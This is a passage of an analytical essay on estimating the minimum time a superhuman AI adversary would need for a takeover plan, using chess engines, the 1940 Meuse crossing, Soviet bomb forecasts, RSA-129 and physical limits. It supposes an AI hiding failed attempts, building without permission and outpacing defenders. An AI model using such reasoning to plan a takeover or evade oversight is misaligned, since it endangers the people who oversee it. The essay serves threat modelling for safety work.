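| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Human won 20–14 |
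| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Xiong was the only player in the queen-for-knight contest to win more than he lost. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin could win consistently at full queen odds, but he had eight minutes and three extra seconds a move. Kaufman calculates that people play about 600 Elo points better against the rook-odds program in slow games than in blitz, compared with the usual estimate of about 500. He thinks a player rated about 2400 would break even against it in slow games. Since Kaufman values a queen at twice a rook, a grandmaster with 90 minutes on the clock would probably beat Leela nearly every time if it had no queen. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are probably right about slow chess, but "reliably" is much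 too strong for blitz.

The comparison with AlphaZero isn't exact, because Leela's developers trained these programs specifically to beat people from a bad position. One developer describes the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread started by Kaufman. They have a program play hundreds of thousands of games a piece down against another program that imitates human play. The program being trained learns which replies people tend to miss, and then plays as if its opponent will miss them. The skill is quite narrow. Kaufman (2025) found that the queen-odds program was about 160 points weaker as Black, because the developers had trained it only as White. Ordinary programs, which play as if every reply will be perfect, are much worse at beating people from a bad position. One amateur with a good blitz rating beat Stockfish at rook odds on his first attempt.

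This makes odds chess, in at least one respect, a better model of an adversary than AlphaZero's games with Stockfish, because the adversary starts with much less than its opponents and wins by exploiting the mistakes they tend to make. Its wins can also be quick. In a month of games tallied by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, Leela started without a knight and scored 92% against opponents with an average rating of 2389. Those games lasted only 30 moves on average. People who beat Leela in the queen-for-knight contest generally needed more than 70 moves.

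The length of a game depends on how well the losing side defends. An analyst who times a takeover plan also has to assume how well the defenders will respond, because steps meant to overcome competent resistance may take much less time, or become unnecessary, if the defenders make mistakes. In the slow games at rook odds, Kaufman found that no player who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it.

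### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero that seemed absent from human games.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play it preferred from lines it rejected. They kept the patterns that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that another AI program could learn from examples. They then turned each pattern into a set of chess puzzles. The four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, solved some puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

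| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each test and the other had 16, so the group went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group tried both sets without the lesson in between, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. A "correct" answer meant only that the player chose AlphaZero's move, and some players mentioned that move in their notes on the final test but played something else.

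Still, the grandmasters mostly understood AlphaZero's plans once they saw them. They called the ideas "clever" or "not natural" and could explain why they worked. These plans belong with the facility purchase in the 100-day project, which analysts accept as soon as they hear of it, not with the medieval householder's air conditioner. Schut and colleagues selected for ideas that someone could learn, so we can't estimate from their study how many of AlphaZero's ideas people couldn't learn.

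The better plans were not particularly short either. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero sent the bishop further, provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king position, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen, which took an extra move. In another, White was a pawn down, but AlphaZero ignored the pawn and slowly advanced on the king's side. The grandmaster who had studied the position remarked that White was "not in a hurry".

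### Endings with a known shortest win

For most chess positions nobody knows the shortest win. The exceptions are positions with at most seven pieces, counting the kings, for which computers have built complete tables of results called tablebases. The method works backwards. The computer lists every position in which one side is checkmated, then every position in which the other side can give checkmate at once, then those in which the defender can't avoid reaching such a position, and so on until it has dealt with every win. If n is the number of moves the attacker needs, with the attacker to move, then

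n = 1 + min [ max n(next position) ]

where the attacker picks the move that gives the minimum and the defender picks the reply that gives the maximum. A move that gives checkmate at once has n = 1.

This n is the chess version of T*, assuming the best defence, and the computer can calculate it exactly because it has checked every alternative. That takes an enormous amount of computation, since there are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces, and a chess game starts with 32.

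An exact minimum lets us measure how far human players were from perfect play. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson brought a table for queen against rook, an ending that grandmasters had considered easy, to a match with the grandmaster Walter Browne. Browne had the queen and started from a position in which perfect play wins the rook in 31 moves, but he couldn't do it within the 50 moves allowed. After some weeks of study he tried another 31-move position and captured the rook on move 50, which was 19 moves more than necessary.

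In the endgame of two bishops against a knight, by contrast, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed in 1851 that the side with the knight could draw by setting up a defensive fortress. Tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win anyway, though it can take them up to 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate, and up to 78 to give mate. The computer therefore found a slow win from the fortress, where someone relying on the 1851 analysis would have listed no winning plan.

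The slowness mattered in practice because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which saves some defenders who would otherwise lose. FIDE extended the limit to 75 moves for this ending and several others in 1988, but returned to 50 in 1992.

Some of the longest wins in chess are beyond human understanding in a fairly strict sense. In 1991 Lewis Stiller published endings that take more than 200 moves to win, and the chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster understood those moves no better than a beginner. This is about as close as chess gets to strong uncontainability, since a person who saw the first 50 moves would have no idea they were leading anywhere. These plans are also slow. The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, and because the endgame table is complete, we know that no quicker forced mate exists from that position.

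Which solution is shortest also depends on the measure. Some tablebases minimise the number of moves to checkmate, and others minimise the number to the next winning capture, pawn promotion or mate. In one simple position, the second kind takes a rook at once and mates on move three, although there is a mate in two.

Even an exact minimum holds only for the moves included in the computer's search. The composer Erik Pogosyants published a chess problem whose main solution ends with White castling, which gives checkmate on the second move. When somebody checked the position with a tablebase, it gave a different win that takes 33 moves. It couldn't find the composer's shorter solution because tablebases leave out castling.

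### One multiplication fewer

In some mathematical problems, a better solution is one with fewer steps. A standard example is multiplying two square tables of numbers, called matrices, using as few multiplications as possible. The school method takes 64 for two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are 2-by-2 matrices, so applying his method twice reduces the 64 multiplications to 7 × 7 = 49.

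That record stood for 56 years in ordinary arithmetic. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests pick the better ones, found a method with 48 multiplications. It used complex numbers, which include the square root of minus one. Within weeks, mathematicians found a version with 48 that doesn't need complex numbers and works in any number system where one can divide by two.

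The record depends on the rules here too. An earlier DeepMind program reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic with the digits 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0. People have had a method that needs only 46 since 1970, but it works only if the entries can be multiplied in either order. The order matters when the entries are matrices, so this method can't be nested the way Strassen's can.

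Saving one multiplication out of 49 is a reduction of 2%. Nesting the method six times would multiply matrices with 4,096 rows using about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The calculation may not finish 12% sooner, because additions and moving numbers around also take time. Human mathematicians had evidently come very close to what the machine could find, although nobody has proved that 48 is the minimum.

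### From the board to the world

The gap between the human best and the machine best is zero in tic-tac-toe, one multiplication in 49 for small matrices, and 19 moves in Browne's second game. In two bishops against a knight, the gap can't be expressed as a ratio, because the old analysis had no winning plan to compare with. An analyst therefore can't allow for a superhuman opponent by applying one standard correction to the time of the fastest plan humans have conceived.

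It is also unclear whether the real gap would be larger or smaller than in these examples. The example domains share many features that would make the gap smaller there. In a board game, every move takes one turn, however clever it is, and no player can skip the middlegame by buying a finished position, as the facility purchase skipped the building work. Chess players and mathematicians had also studied these problems intensively before computers were applied to them. Far fewer people have searched for the fastest way to take over the world, and their list of plans is presumably much less complete than the list of chess openings.

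However, a game gives a program an enormous advantage that the world doesn't. AlphaZero could play tens of millions of practice games against itself in hours because its simulation of chess was perfect and took very little computation. A chess move also always does exactly what the player intends. An adversary that tries a new material or tests a refitted factory has to wait for the result, and a seller may refuse to sell to it. The adversary will most resemble AlphaZero when its task is mostly thinking and it can check the answer quickly by computer, as with the 20-day design rather than the 40 days of building.

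Selection makes this worse, because researchers first built superhuman programs for problems where a computer can score answers automatically, and they used those scores for training. A takeover plan has no such score before the attempt, which is a reason to expect the adversary's plans to fail more often than AlphaZero's record would suggest. But a failed plan doesn't raise T*, and an adversary that can hide its failures may get to try again.

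## Past estimates of how long a rival would need

Chess players can look up the shortest win in some endings, but generals and intelligence analysts have usually had to wait and see what the enemy did. A rival may finish sooner than they expected for ordinary reasons. In the 100-day project, perhaps none of the analysts thought of buying a facility, or one of them did and the rest were sure the owner would never sell. The opponent may also have put up the building as they expected, but in 20 days instead of 40.

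Yudkowsky's objection is about plans that nobody on the analysts' side has thought of. Analysts who dismiss the purchase, or who misjudge how fast builders work, have already thought of the plan their opponent uses to beat them. They need better judgement or data, and the opponent doesn't have to be smarter than they are.

### The Meuse, May 1940

The French army expected the main German attack of 1940 to come through Belgium. Further south, its front ran along the river Meuse, behind the wooded hills and narrow roads of the Ardennes. French planners thought an army arriving there would have to wait for its heavy artillery before it could force a crossing. General Aimé Doumenc, a senior staff officer at French headquarters, admitted afterwards that they had assumed the Germans would follow French procedure. The planners had expected the wait to last five or six days, which would have given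 them time to reinforce the sector.

German tanks reached the Meuse on 12 May, the third day of the invasion. The next day, German aircraft bombed the French positions for hours in place of the artillery that had not yet arrived, and infantry began crossing in rubber boats that afternoon. The Germans had paused for about a day, so the French estimate was too long by four or five days.

Doumenc's colleagues may have been right about how slowly heavy guns move, but they wrongly treated the guns as necessary. The Germans needed heavy fire on the far bank, and aircraft could supply it.

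French officers had already conceived a fast German crossing of the Meuse. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the French Second Army in a war, ran an exercise in which the Germans attacked through the Ardennes. He gave them 60 hours to reach the river and another day to cross it. In 1940 they reached it in about 57 hours and crossed the next day. Other officers accused Prételat of pessimism. The Germans had also shown in Poland, eight months before they attacked France, what their dive bombers could do for ground troops.

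The German high command had much the same doubts. At a war game in February 1940, General Heinz Guderian proposed crossing the Meuse on the fifth day, but the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, thought the ninth or tenth more realistic. Guderian crossed on the fourth. An article from the French Army (2019) stresses the considerable risks the Germans took by attacking through the Ardennes, so the French had reason to think the plan unlikely. But a planner who wants a lower bound must also count risky plans that can work.

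The French were also timing a plan that the Germans later changed. Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018) cites the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, who points out that the first three German drafts, written between October 1939 and January 1940, aimed the main attack at Belgium. *Trying Not to Lose It*, a study of the Allied defeat, counts "preoccupation with a single course of action" among the Allies' three major shortcomings. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, the French expected the Germans to lose momentum even after the breakthrough, because attackers in the First World War always had.

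### The CIA and the first Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, Americans wanted to know how long it would be before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb of its own. Their answers ranged from two years to 20 years to never, according to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum that President Truman received in July of that year, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible". The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

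The most probable date was therefore almost four years too late. The earliest date matters more here because it was a claimed lower bound, and the Soviets beat it by about ten months. The CIA expected them to need five years from the date of the memorandum and thought they couldn't possibly do it in less than two, but they took less than 14 months.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that he had been off by only a "few months", but that is true only of the earliest date the agency had given. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it, CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb (Burr 2009).

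The analysts had very little information from inside the Soviet Union, so they used the American project as a template. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes a report from June 1947. The analysts thought the Soviets had at best a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to go from that reactor to their first test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

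This is the mistake Sokolsky made about the aeroplane, since the time one project took is not a minimum for every other. But the 31 months were almost exactly right. The Soviets started their first experimental reactor on 25 December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. Gordin adds that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. The January 1950 date was wrong by five months because the analysts counted from a date five months too late.

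Over the next year, their projections became, in Steury's words, "more precise but less accurate", mainly because of uranium.

### The ore that was too poor to use

The Americans had ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2%. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, chaired a British-American trust that bought up uranium around the world. In a secret letter that he wrote in December, Groves (1945) reported that the trust's countries controlled 97% of the output from countries then producing uranium. CIA analysts believed that this shortage, together with export controls on equipment, would hold the Soviets back whatever their scientists could do.

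Groves described a way around this limit in the same letter. He listed large deposits of low-grade ore that somebody might develop over ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs". The trust's countries held only 35% of these deposits, and Russia and Argentina held the rest. He judged that the Soviets could not use theirs unless they completely disregarded production costs.

Groves had thought of the plan that defeated his monopoly, but he described it in half a sentence and set it aside as too expensive. Stalin went ahead despite the expense. In Gordin's account, he pushed an impoverished economy towards building the bomb and sent prospectors across Central Asia. The Soviets also mined in the countries they occupied. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate put more than four-fifths of their uranium production at the time outside the Soviet Union, mostly in Saxony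 and Czechoslovakia.

Western intelligence even had evidence that the Soviets were following it. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it at that purity. CIA analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but decided that Soviet ore supplies, which they had estimated from prewar geological surveys, could not support a programme of that size. Steury finds it incredible in retrospect that they paid so little attention to the calcium. They were so sure that ore would limit the Soviets that they dismissed evidence that the Soviets had got past that limit.

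The Americans handled another supposed bottleneck better. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that a reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. By July 1949 the Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. If the Soviets used only heavy water, they couldn't have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The Americans had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, but they refused to rule it out. They also had signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, so they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. The Soviet production reactor, running since June 1948, used graphite. If the Americans had dropped the graphite route for lack of evidence, their earliest date would have been wrong by nearly two years instead of ten months.

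### Groves's twenty years

Groves's estimate was much further off than the CIA's. In November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, or five to seven with American, British and Swiss help. The chairman got him to agree that this was a guess, and he said the true figure might just as well be 40 or 50 years. The Soviets had a bomb less than four years after the hearing, so his estimate of 15 to 20 years was at least 11 years too long.

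When a senator asked about raw materials, Groves declined to discuss them in public. His secret near-monopoly of uranium made him more confident, but Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, traces his estimate mainly to his belief that Soviet industry was too weak. Groves knew how much the Manhattan Project had demanded of American industry, and that even German industry had been unable to support a bomb programme. American industrialists also told him that the Soviets lacked the means. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, had seen his company complete the plutonium works at Hanford in 27 months. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to do the same, even with the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought that, without American knowledge, they would need ten years to build a gas diffusion plant for separating uranium.

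Carpenter misjudged how long a known step would take. The Soviets had a production reactor running less than three years after Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb little more than a year after that. Rafferty may have been closer about diffusion plants, but his figure didn't matter, because a plutonium bomb doesn't need a diffusion plant. The Americans had built both reactors and diffusion plants to follow two routes to a bomb, so an analyst who copied their whole project into a critical path would have included years of work that the Soviets could leave until later.

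Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way you did. The Soviets also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and neither Groves nor the CIA allowed for their help. According to Burr, the spies saved the Soviets a year or two. Without them, the test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, so spying explains at most about half of the CIA's error.

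Some scientists came much closer. A committee at the University of Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned in June 1945 that the Soviets would need three or four years. A few months later, 300 scientists at Los Alamos advised the government not to use the American experience as a guide, since everybody now knew that a bomb could work. But Gordin doubts that the scientists who expected the Soviets to be quick understood the problem better than Groves. The shortages Groves worried about slowed the Soviets down more than the physics did, and the scientists hadn't foreseen what Stalin would do to overcome them.

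Gordin also complains that few of these people said what they were timing. "Having the bomb" could mean a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and this vagueness let people keep saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949. By contrast, anyone who calculates a nuclear breakout time today has to specify how much material a country must produce.

### RSA-129

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA cipher in 1977. Anyone can break an RSA message by factoring a certain large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* included a challenge to break a message protected by a 129-digit number, later known as RSA-129. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers.

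In April 1994, less than 17 years later, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors and the decrypted message, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". About 600 volunteers had run the calculation on roughly 1,600 machines over eight months.

People often tell this story as a triumph of new mathematics over a confident forecast. But most of the error was there in 1977. In their own paper on the cipher, published in 1978, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave a formula for the number of operations that the fastest method known to them would need to factor a number n, where ln is the natural logarithm:

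operations ≈ exp( √( ln n × ln ln n ) )

For RSA-129 this comes to about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the paper's assumed speed of a million operations a second, one computer would need about 19,000 years. The magazine's estimate of 40 quadrillion years is two trillion times as long, and longer than the paper's figure for a 300-digit number. The error, whatever its cause, was in the duration of a known step, and anyone with the formula could have corrected it that year.

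Atkins and his colleagues got from 19,000 years to eight months by changing the plan. They saved most of the time by dividing the work among many faster machines, but they also used the quadratic sieve, a method that Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, so nobody could have listed it in 1977. They estimated their total computing at about 5,000 years' work for a machine carrying out a million instructions a second. That seems to be perhaps a quarter of the work the formula predicts, though the comparison is rough because an instruction isn't quite the same as an operation in the formula.

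New methods have more recently lowered estimates of the hardware needed for the same problem. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA by a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. RSA keys are now usually 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a number of that size in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware. Most of the reduction in qubits came from techniques that he and others had published since 2019.

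The calculation now takes longer, but an attacker would still probably finish sooner, since a machine with a million qubits should be ready well before one with 20 million. An analyst in 2019 who had timed only the eight-hour run would have missed this, because the new plan saves time on building the machine. Nobody has built either machine, so both figures are estimates on paper. Even so, the new plan is a good example of one that the best-informed people hadn't conceived in 2019, and one of them found it six years later.

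### The German bomb

American scientists overestimated Nazi Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb. In 1942 they feared that Germany would have one before they did, and many thought the Germans were well ahead. By early 1944 British intelligence considered a German bomb unlikely. Groves agreed, but in a memo quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog he refused to disregard the danger until someone explained away the early interest of German scientists and the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

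Later that year, Groves's intelligence team in Europe, the Alsos Mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind the American one. When the mission captured the physicist Walther Bothe in 1945, he described a programme of a few small groups. Werner Heisenberg worked with ten other physicists, and one man in Leipzig had only his wife to help. These findings are very hard to reconcile with Steury's claim that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb.

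Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb or even a self-sustaining reactor. Nobody can say how many years off the scientists were, because the Germans never finished a bomb. Mirror-imaging seems to have played a part here too, since the Americans assumed that Germany was making the same kind of effort as they were. Houghton stresses that American atomic intelligence on Germany and on the Soviet Union was one continuous programme with many of the same people. Within about five years, much the same community had overestimated Germany and underestimated the Soviet Union.

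Nobody knows how quickly Germany could have built a bomb if its leaders had followed the best available plan from 1939, so the German case doesn't show that T* was long. People who feared a German bomb were wrong about what Germany would do, but they may have been right about what it could have done. A rival that finishes earlier than estimated proves that the estimate was not a lower bound, but a rival that is slow or gives up may have chosen a bad plan. Historical cases can therefore show that a claimed minimum is too long, but they can never prove that one is right.

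### What a few famous cases can support

| Estimate | Time expected | Time taken | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at the Meuse | 5 or 6 days | about 1 day | fast crossing conceived but dismissed |
| Soviet bomb, CIA, from July 1948 | 5 years | under 14 months | use of poor ore conceived but dismissed |
| Soviet bomb, Groves, from November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | under 4 years | wrong durations for known industrial steps |
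| RSA-129, from August 1977 | 40 quadrillion years | under 17 years | wrong duration for a known method |
| German bomb, feared in 1942 | sooner than the American one | never finished | rival made far less effort than expected |

None of the big surprises in the table came mainly from a plan that nobody had conceived. The clearest examples of such plans are the quadratic sieve and Gidney's newer methods. But the cases in the table don't show that analysts who listen to their dissenters have little to fear from plans missing from their lists. When thousands of people worry about a question for years, somebody will usually have mentioned the plan that eventually works, and historians will find the memo. The analysts didn't know at the time which memo to believe. Prételat's exercise is famous because the Germans later did what he had imagined, and hardly anyone remembers any exercises other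 French generals may have run on attacks that never came.

The good forecasts of the Soviet bomb have the same problem, since guesses ran from two years to never and some were bound to be close. Time's *Science Striking Twelve* later called some of the early guesses "remarkably accurate", giving the example of the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, who in 1946 had said about five years.

It is also impossible to work out from these cases how often estimates of this kind fail, because people remember them for going badly wrong. If analysts had made 1,000 such estimates in the past century, historians would have plenty of disasters to write about whether 20 or 500 had been disastrously long. Successes get less attention. The Americans announced China's first nuclear test in 1964 a few weeks before it happened, and Gordin gives this half a sentence at the end of a long essay about failure.

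None of these rivals was smarter than the people timing them. Halder was as sceptical about a quick crossing of the Meuse as Doumenc was, even though Halder's own side made the crossing. The Germans saved time by taking a risk, and the Soviets by spying and by ignoring costs that would have stopped an American project. An AI system might well have similar advantages, and analysts can allow for them without assuming its plans are beyond human understanding.

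If analysts can be this wrong about their equals, they have no good reason to expect to do better against a smarter adversary. But we can't infer from the size of their errors how much time such an adversary would save. Human researchers took four years after Rivest's estimate to develop the quadratic sieve, and six years to cut the number of qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit key by a factor of 20. A much more capable mind might have done either in an afternoon, or might have found that nothing better was possible.

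## Which limits on speed are physical and which are not

However clever an adversary is, it can't send a message faster than light, get more energy out of a battery than the battery holds, or cool a hot object without somewhere for the heat to go. People who defend timing estimates can appeal to limits like these without listing any plans. If natural law sets a minimum time for a kind of step, that minimum applies to every plan that includes it, even one that no human would recognise as workable.

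This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's objection because it doesn't require us to understand the adversary. Physicists may well discover new laws, perhaps with an AI system's help, but a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have already tested it. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's without changing how we expect apples to fall. An adversary could conceivably find a way around the speed of light in conditions nobody has studied, but ignoring that possibility is a very small risk compared with the others in a timing estimate.

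The physical floor for a kind of step is the least time that the laws of nature allow for it. Physical floors are real lower bounds, and the defenders are right to rely on them. But most are very short, and people who estimate months or years usually have other kinds of limits in mind.

### Four tiers of limits

| What sets the time | Example | Time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | a signal reaching the far side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | nothing known |
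| Existing materials and organisms | *E. coli* bacteria doubling in number | about 20 minutes | a different organism |
| Current engineering practice | turning raw material into finished computer chips | 14 to 24 weeks | new machines or another process |
| Institutions | environmental review of a large US federal project | 4.5 years on average | new rules, or breaking the old ones |

The signal has to travel 20,000 kilometres, half the Earth's circumference, which takes about 0.07 seconds at light's speed of 300,000 kilometres a second. In an optical fibre it takes about 0.1 seconds, because light travels about a third more slowly in glass. Only the 0.07 seconds is a minimum for every signal that follows the Earth's surface, since a radio link can avoid most of the delay that glass adds.

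Heat is more complicated because physics fixes the formula, but a builder can choose some of the values that go into it. Heat takes roughly L²/α to spread through a slab, where L is the thickness and α measures how readily the material evens out differences in temperature. For a metre of concrete, that is about 12 days. No amount of intelligence changes the formula, but making the slab ten centimetres thick cuts the wait to about three hours. Conservation of energy works the same way. Melting a tonne of steel takes about 1.3 gigajoules, which a one-megawatt supply delivers in about 20 minutes and a hundred-megawatt supply in 13 seconds.

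The 20-minute doubling time is more or less fixed for *E. coli* in good conditions, but another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, can double in under ten minutes. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, yet some special cements can carry traffic within hours. Rates like these limit only those who use that particular organism or material.

The 14-week figure for chips comes from a commenter whom Sokolsky quotes in *Contra EY*. The commenter thinks a superintelligence might shorten it, but not with new software alone. Somebody would first have to design and install faster machines. An adversary that needs new chips this month must therefore use today's factories, even if no law of physics requires chips to take that long.

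Institutions cause some of the longest delays. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* gives the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which spent $20 million and several years just planning its next big collider. The 4.5 years in the table is the White House Council on Environmental Quality's average for environmental reviews from 2010 to 2018. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for most such reviews, but no law can shorten the time concrete takes to cool. An adversary that has a government's help, or builds without permission, may not have to wait even two years.

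The gaps between tiers can be enormous even for a single task. A parcel can't reach the other side of the world in less than 0.07 seconds. A rocket on a ballistic path would take about 45 minutes, a cargo plane about a day, and a container ship several weeks. Customs officers may then hold it for a month.

### From the physical universe to thirty years

Sokolsky is right that even a creature with an IQ of 500 would be "limited by our physical universe", but concludes from this that it would have to spend decades before it could do without human hands. The limit on signal speed doesn't support that conclusion. To fill 30 years with signal delays alone, an adversary would have to send about seven billion messages to the far side of the Earth and wait for the answer to each before sending the next.

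Sokolsky is thinking of experiments, not messages. Suppose each experiment takes a week because something has to grow or set. His figure of thirty years would then require about 1,500 experiments in a row, each of which the adversary can't begin until it knows the result of the one before. If it can run a hundred at once, or learn in one experiment what people would learn in ten, fewer have to be done in sequence. Sokolsky's argument depends on how many do, and he doesn't estimate that number.

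One of his readers agreed that an AI system would need lots of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but wasn't sure it would have to be as slow as people are. The reader thought a need for secrecy might slow it down a lot, while human cooperation would speed it up. Both factors depend on the adversary's circumstances rather than on physics.

Sokolsky also cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping computer chip density growing at its usual rate takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. Sokolsky concludes that an AI system would need exponentially growing resources too. He may be right, but chip density kept growing at about the same rate because the industry put in the extra effort. The study is good evidence that progress takes more and more research effort, but much weaker evidence that it has to take longer for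 an adversary with a vast supply of researchers.

None of this shows that an AI system could do without people soon. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI systems could keep growing their own population even if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree about how capable today's humanoid robots are, whether companies would profit from building the rest of what AI systems would need, and how much workers know that nobody has written down. Knowledge of physics alone can't settle these questions.

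### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a more careful attempt to estimate how fast an economy run by AI systems could grow in the physical world. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, calls it a rough note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct them. Forethought guesses that workers would become about twice as productive, better-run firms would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it. Together, these changes would increase output about tenfold.

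In the second stage, robots build factories that build more robots, and the key measure is how long their number takes to double. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). If they made only factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, so it estimates a year or less.

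The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that cost applies only if the factory already exists, and building new factories in a few weeks would be extremely expensive, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less, because AI systems would replace the human planners whose salaries are part of the cost.

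Neither method includes a physical limit on speed. Both start from the prices and output of existing factories, which reflect engineering practice, and then apply a guessed adjustment for better management. The note also gives inconsistent estimates for the first doubling, which would take on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" in part of the appendix.

After that the pace picks up, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. From the experience of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times for each halving of the doubling time. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the growth would go roughly like this:

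| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years until a doubling takes less than a week | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 | about 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 | about a billion-fold |

In the middle row, the number of robots doubles three times at a year each, three times at six months each, and so on. The first six doublings take about three-quarters of the six years. So even on Forethought's assumptions, an economy that ends up doubling in days takes years to reach that speed. Those years are not a lower bound, though, because Forethought allows that an AI system might develop advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things at a very small scale) without waiting for an industrial boom.

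Forethought's third stage is very small machines, and it estimates their top speed from biology. Some bacteria populations double within hours, but bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robot populations could eventually double.

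Forethought treats the flies both as proof that a speed is possible and as an upper limit on speed, but only the first is justified. The flies prove that something with a brain can double in days, but a machine might do it faster. It might also be slower, because flies don't have to make computer chips, and other organisms have already made their food.

Forethought uses a physical limit to estimate how many robots the Earth could support. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet, so if robots used 5% of it and needed 100 watts each, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. This limits the number of robots but not how fast they reach that number. Forethought then calculates how short the doubling time would be by that point if experience kept making robots cheaper, and gets results from a few days in the cautious case to less than a second in the aggressive one. No factory could ship parts, let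 alone assemble them, in under a second. The calculation produces such a short time because it extends a learning curve without including a physical minimum.

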